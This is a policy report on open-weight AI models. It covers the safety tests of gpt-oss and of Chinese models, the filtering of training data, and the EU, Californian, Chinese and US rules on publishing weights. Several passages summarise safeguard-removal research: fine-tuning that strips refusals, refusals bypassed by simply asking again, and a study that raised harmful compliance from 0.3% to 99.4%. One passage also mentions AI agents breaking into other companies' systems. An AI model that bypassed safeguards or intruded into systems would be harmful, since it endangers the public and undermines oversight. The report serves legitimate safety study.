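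Opponents of publishing weights can also cite the short lag between closed and open models. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If a repair takes six months to reach every hospital and water company and the lag is two months, the last to receive it are exposed for four months. A longer lag would give defenders more time, but it would also make open models less useful to everyone else.

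The underlying disagreement between the two sides is about how well the safeguards on closed models work, which can't be determined from the length of the lag between closed and open models. If the safeguards stop most criminals, a release can add a lot of risk even when an equally capable closed model is already on sale. The release adds much less risk if criminals can easily get around the safeguards.

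An average lag can also hide larger gaps in the abilities that matter most. K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but on ExploitBench it scored less than half as much as the leading US models. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those models matched closed models released before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each made a large jump in April 2026, and AISI doesn't predict how soon open models will catch up with those two. Raschka also leaves out unreleased models, so companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

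### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before releasing these models OpenAI asked whether attackers could retrain the larger one to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

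To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, then used OpenAI's training methods to improve it at biology and, separately, at hacking. OpenAI didn't publish these versions.

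They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High". For biology, they also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

- In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the rest. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though some of the gaps were within the margin of error.
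- SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, gpt-oss was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web access.
- In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 or level with it. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in any of these areas, and OpenAI released it in August 2025.

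The study is much more informative than a count of refusals, because it tests the model that a determined attacker would have. Some of its weaknesses make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, which would probably have improved too. The small training sets and simple scaffolds have the opposite effect. A result near o3's was also less reassuring than it might seem, because OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

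Attackers could also improve on the results after the release. Wallace and colleagues blamed most of the hacking failures on general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. A better scaffold might fix some of these problems without changing the weights, and OpenAI couldn't then withdraw the model.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A model trained to refuse some requests still has the knowledge to answer them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning such knowledge in the first place. They built a filter to remove text related to biological threats from training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

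A program first searched every document for terms from a list and flagged those containing two or more. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage fell below this threshold and were kept without further checks. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final training stage and kept the harmless ones. This check used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

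The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats but about as well on everything else. More importantly, the effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while existing safeguards often fail within a few hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model. An attacker with more money and data could retrain the model on more tokens. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included alongside a question, for instance by a search tool. Another safeguard helped with this, but no combination O'Brien and colleagues tried could withstand an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

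Partly filtering training data may achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out some harmful text and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. The remaining half may have been enough for the model to learn from.

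### Safety tests of the Chinese releases of 2026

Moonshot used filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. AsiaOne reports that the company removed material related to hacking from the training text and practice tasks but kept general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

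The filtered version therefore failed twice as many tasks, 19.0% instead of 9.5%, but still succeeded at about four out of five. It also did better than K3. One likely reason it kept so much hacking ability is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Filtering the later stages can't erase what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because much of it is ordinary programming.

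Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This condition is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss, because a model that is better at hacking than every other open-weight model still meets it if some closed model is better.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures until Moonshot released the weights. Outsiders can now test the filtered version, but to confirm the 9.5-point reduction they would also need the unfiltered one, which Moonshot has good reason to keep private.

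Other leading Chinese developers gave the public less to examine. Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before its release, but such tests help readers only if someone publishes the results. Alibaba's model cards rarely discuss safety.

Outside tests fill some of the gaps. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. That was early enough to warn defenders but left little time to change the model. AISI met hardly any resistance from safeguards when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but asking again was enough to get past the refusal. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from either model, so its results probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

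After Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the model's refusals. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its refusals. A developer that tested only direct requests could have published the 0.3% figure and made the model look very safe.

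## What governments require of open-weight releases

Developers who publish weights can have legal duties in the European Union, California and China, but the three sets of rules apply to different things. EU law covers putting a model on the market, Californian law covers releases of the very largest models, and Chinese law covers services that people build with models. In December 2026, the main rules are:

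| | Who has duties | What the public gets | What open releases are spared | Who enforces it, and since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models available in the EU | A summary of the training content | Some documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office; duties since August 2025, penalties since August 2026 |
| California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | A report on each model, and more from large companies | Nothing | The state's Attorney General, since January 2026 |
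| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Labels on generated content | Publishing weights without offering such a service | The Cyberspace Administration; services since August 2023, labels since September 2025 |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, so China's Moonshot AI and Z.ai have the same duties as France's Mistral.

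Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Exceptions include large models that can only transcribe speech. Training Qwen3-8B took an estimated 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the threshold. A typical model with a billion weights is close to the threshold, so most of the small models that dominate the hub's downloads are probably below it.

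| Duty | Free and open-source release | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
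| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attackers | Does not apply | Applies |

Only the training summary has to be public. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can request the technical documentation, but ordinary readers have no right to see it.

The Commission reasons that an open release already makes a model fairly transparent, so the developer can skip some of the documentation. But the weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright still apply.

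To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about using the model. That information must include at least the types of input and output and the model's capabilities and limitations. Limitations are among the details model cards most often leave out, and a developer that doesn't describe them anywhere could lose the exemption.

The developer also can't charge for the model. It can still sell access through its own service, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do, as long as people can use the weights without buying anything. The Commission treats collecting personal data as payment unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Under the guidelines, a publisher would therefore lose the exemption if it used the contact details that visitors to a gated repository share before downloading for marketing. A gate that checks users' identities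 is acceptable if it doesn't unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country.

### Testing Kimi K3's licence

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and share the model. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include separate commercial licences for specific uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 appears not to qualify, because larger companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

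K3's other special condition, that very large products display the model's name, is easier to defend because the Commission accepts requirements to credit the developer. Kimi K2's licence had only this condition, so the Commission might accept that licence. This is uncertain because the condition depends on the number of users, and the Commission rejects restrictions on use that start at a certain number.

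GLM-5.3's licence is harder to judge because it requires a security review for the largest cloud companies. The Commission allows safety terms that restrict dangerous applications, provided they are proportionate and don't unfairly single out certain users. Z.ai's condition depends on the size of the company, not on what its customers do with the model, so the licence would probably fail too. Qwen3-8B's Apache 2.0 licence passes easily.

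A release that fails the test can still be legal, but its developer has to prepare the documentation and appoint an EU representative, as the developer of a closed model does. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Models with systemic risk

The exemption disappears if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The usual estimate of 6 × weights × training tokens gives a rough idea of which models this includes. For a developer that trains on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, the threshold is:

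10²⁵ / (6 × 36 × 10¹²) ≈ 46 billion weights

For a mixture-of-experts model, the 46 billion includes only the weights that process each token. Outsiders can't confirm whether a model is above the threshold, because they depend on the developer for the number of training tokens.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models expected the rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that a fixed threshold might soon fail to identify the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

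Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form for recording the information the Act requires. Developers of exempt open-source models don't have to complete it. Companies that don't sign the Code must show compliance in another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

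The Code also requires developers of models with systemic risk to use independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: when the developer has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or when it can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

People who adapt someone else's model rarely take on any of these duties. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, they may count as providers if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Qwen3-8B, that would mean further training on about 12 trillion tokens. A short training run that removes a model's refusals falls far below this threshold, even though it may matter more for safety than anything in the original developer's paperwork.

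### The 2026 amendment and the first enforcement

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the duties for general-purpose models are unchanged. The amended paragraph on codes of practice no longer includes the Commission's option to make a code valid throughout the EU by a formal act.

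The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Fake sexual images were the clearest case of added risk from open models in the review by Kapoor and colleagues, so this is probably the new rule that matters most for open image models.

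The ban's reach is less clear. It applies to AI systems, and a model's weights don't become a system until someone adds software to run them. But the amendment's introduction mentions open-source releases when discussing which corrections are reasonable, so lawmakers evidently had them in mind. The second part of the ban doesn't cover a system if users can produce the images only after "significant technical modification". Many cases may depend on whether an hour of further training counts as significant.

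The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish trade site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than thirty companies received them. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had not published training summaries or joined voluntary talks.

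In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer can comply by switching off access to a closed model, but can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### California

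California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the act followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would have to use about 460 billion weights for each token to reach 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can exceed the law's threshold after pre-training.

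The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has no exemption for open models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. By the time of release, the developer must publish a report with:

- its website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the types of output it produces
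- the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

A model card that includes all this is enough. A typical card for a large model already includes most of these items, so the basic report gives readers little new information.

Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies can black out trade secrets and security details, but generally have to explain why.

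The definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of the marginal-risk argument. It excludes dangers from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the public can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's open-weight model. This stops developers from each claiming that their release adds little risk beyond the one before.

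Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. This requirement works less well for open-weight models, because a developer that can't see how people use its model may learn of an incident only from the news.

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The text doesn't limit its duties to American companies, but the state would have difficulty collecting a penalty from a developer with no business in the United States. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

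A separate California law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about their training data, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* page. The requirement has no computing threshold, so it covers much smaller models too.

### Federal policy and the Chinese models

Congress has not passed a comparable national law. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The Trump administration later took what Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) calls a light regulatory approach. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but did not pass one,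 which left California free to enact its own law.

The release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 shifted the debate to whether Americans should be able to use Chinese models at all (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). The distillation accusations against Chinese developers added to the pressure.

CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a newsletter article from 15 October, sets out what the government had and had not done by then:

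| Option | Status in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| General ban on Chinese open-weight models | Not adopted |
| Adding the developers to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to the companies on it | Not adopted |
| Ban on federal agencies buying or using Chinese models (H.R. 10670) | Bill introduced on 1 October |
| Ban on the Department of Defense using models linked to ten Chinese companies | In the Senate's proposed defence bill |

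Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but it wouldn't by itself stop anyone from downloading K3. The two proposed bans on government use would affect American software companies more directly. Under H.R. 10670, a company that built its product on a Chinese model could not sell that product to the federal government.

The Senate's proposal also covers "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a banned model by fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or distillation. An official could often detect a fine-tuned or quantised copy of Qwen by comparing weights, but would mostly have to rely on the seller to say whether a model was distilled from Qwen, and many sellers may not know.

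American companies have tried to prevent distillation themselves. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the measures cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent. These defences can't affect models that are already public, including any trained by distillation.

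### China

Chinese law has no specific rules for publishing weights. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. The measures cover Moonshot's Kimi chatbot, but they would not cover merely uploading K3 to Hugging Face.

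A company whose service could influence public opinion has to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee published in 2024 to guide these assessments, set the pass marks. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. It also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

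The same document required companies building on someone else's model to choose one that its developer had already filed. This favours Chinese open-weight models in China, because an unfiled foreign model can't be the basis of a public service. A model downloaded in Germany may have passed the Chinese assessment, but the results aren't on the model card, and the tests mainly concern content that is unlawful in China.

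Since 1 September 2025, services also have to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Some labels are visible, such as a note beside a picture, and others are in the file's metadata. The EU has a similar rule, and systems already on the market by August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. In both places, the software around the model normally adds the label, so a person who runs the weights at home can leave that software out.

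### Whether use policies bind anyone

Developers also set rules through use policies, which might forbid people to use a model for weapons, fraud or surveillance. Chae and colleagues argue that these policies rarely bind anyone when the model has a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

Their argument starts from a difference between the two documents. An open-source licence grants permission to everyone, and nobody has to agree to it first. A use policy restricts what people may do, so it generally binds only those who have agreed to it. US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), for example, a court held that a customer was not bound by terms behind a link he had never clicked.

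The licence can also contradict the policy. Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights to copy, change and share the work for any purpose. If a developer grants those rights in the repository but publishes a policy on its website that forbids certain uses, a user can reasonably rely on the licence. Even if the policy were binding, the developer would rarely know that someone had broken it.

Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which have an Apache 2.0 licence, fit this argument well. A person could download Qwen3-8B and read every file in the repository without learning that Alibaba has a usage policy.

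The argument is weaker for gated models. A visitor who has to log in and accept a use policy before downloading has agreed to it, and courts are much more willing to enforce that kind of agreement. But it binds only that visitor, so if they upload the weights elsewhere, someone who downloads that copy hasn't accepted the policy.

Chae and colleagues also overstate what Apache 2.0 rules out. They cite Section 9 to show that users don't have to accept the licence, but that section is about offering warranties and support. They describe the conditions for sharing in Section 4 as exhaustive, but the section lets people who modify a work add their own terms to the modified version. A company could therefore fine-tune Qwen and forbid certain uses of the result. Correcting these errors doesn't make a usage policy on the original model effective, because anyone can still get that model under the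 original terms.

One proposal is to write restrictions into licences designed for open-weight models. Some developers already do this, including Meta with Llama. One difficulty, which its proponents acknowledge, is that courts may decide that nobody owns copyright in weights because a computer program produced them. A licence that depends on copyright would then have little force.

The European Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions in an open-source licence but not general limits on use. A developer that puts a long list of forbidden uses into the licence makes the list more binding but risks losing the AI Act's open-source exemption. It can keep the exemption by using a permissive licence and publishing the list separately, but the list then binds hardly anyone.

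### What a hub can remove

A hub can restrict a model more effectively than a use policy can, because the hub controls the servers. Hugging Face can delete a file, a repository or a whole account, block downloads while leaving the page up, or require users to request access to a model. In June 2022, it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a message board full of abuse. Copies remained available elsewhere.

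The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content and to give uploaders reasons for removing their content. It doesn't require companies to search everything users upload. A hub with over three million models depends heavily on these reports and on automatic scans for malicious code.

Removing one repository may leave other copies of the model on the same hub. The hub can use file hashes to find exact copies in other accounts, but to find quantised or fine-tuned versions it has to compare the weights or rely on uploaders to fill in the base-model field honestly.

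Deleting a model from a hub also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, which they can upload to a hub in another country. If the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove Chinese models, Alibaba's ModelScope could still offer them. Removal still has some value because it stops casual users from finding a harmful model and breaks programs that download the model each time they start.

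### Whether any rule requires a reproducible score

None of these rules requires the benchmark scores on a model card to be reproducible. In California, even the largest companies only have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law there forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a coding score usually isn't one. China's pass marks are for the authorities, and the developer of an exempt open-source model in the EU doesn't have to report any test results. A developer that invented a score could break ordinary laws against misleading advertising, but those laws don't require it to publish its test prompts and settings.

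The EU's rules for systemic-risk models come closest to requiring evaluations that others can check. Developers must document how they evaluated the model, including the criteria, metrics and results, according to Springlex's *Annex 11*, a copy of that part of the Act. METR (2025) has written a template for safety frameworks, based partly on the Code of Practice, that lists reproducibility among the standards for evaluations. But these evaluations mainly cover dangerous abilities, and the documentation goes to the AI Office. The Office could use its testing powers to rerun a developer's evaluation, while readers would still have to rely on the model card.

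Benchmark scores can still have legal consequences. Under the Code, a developer can avoid outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this depends partly on comparable benchmark results. A few points' difference in a score could therefore affect whether independent testers examine a model before anyone can download it.
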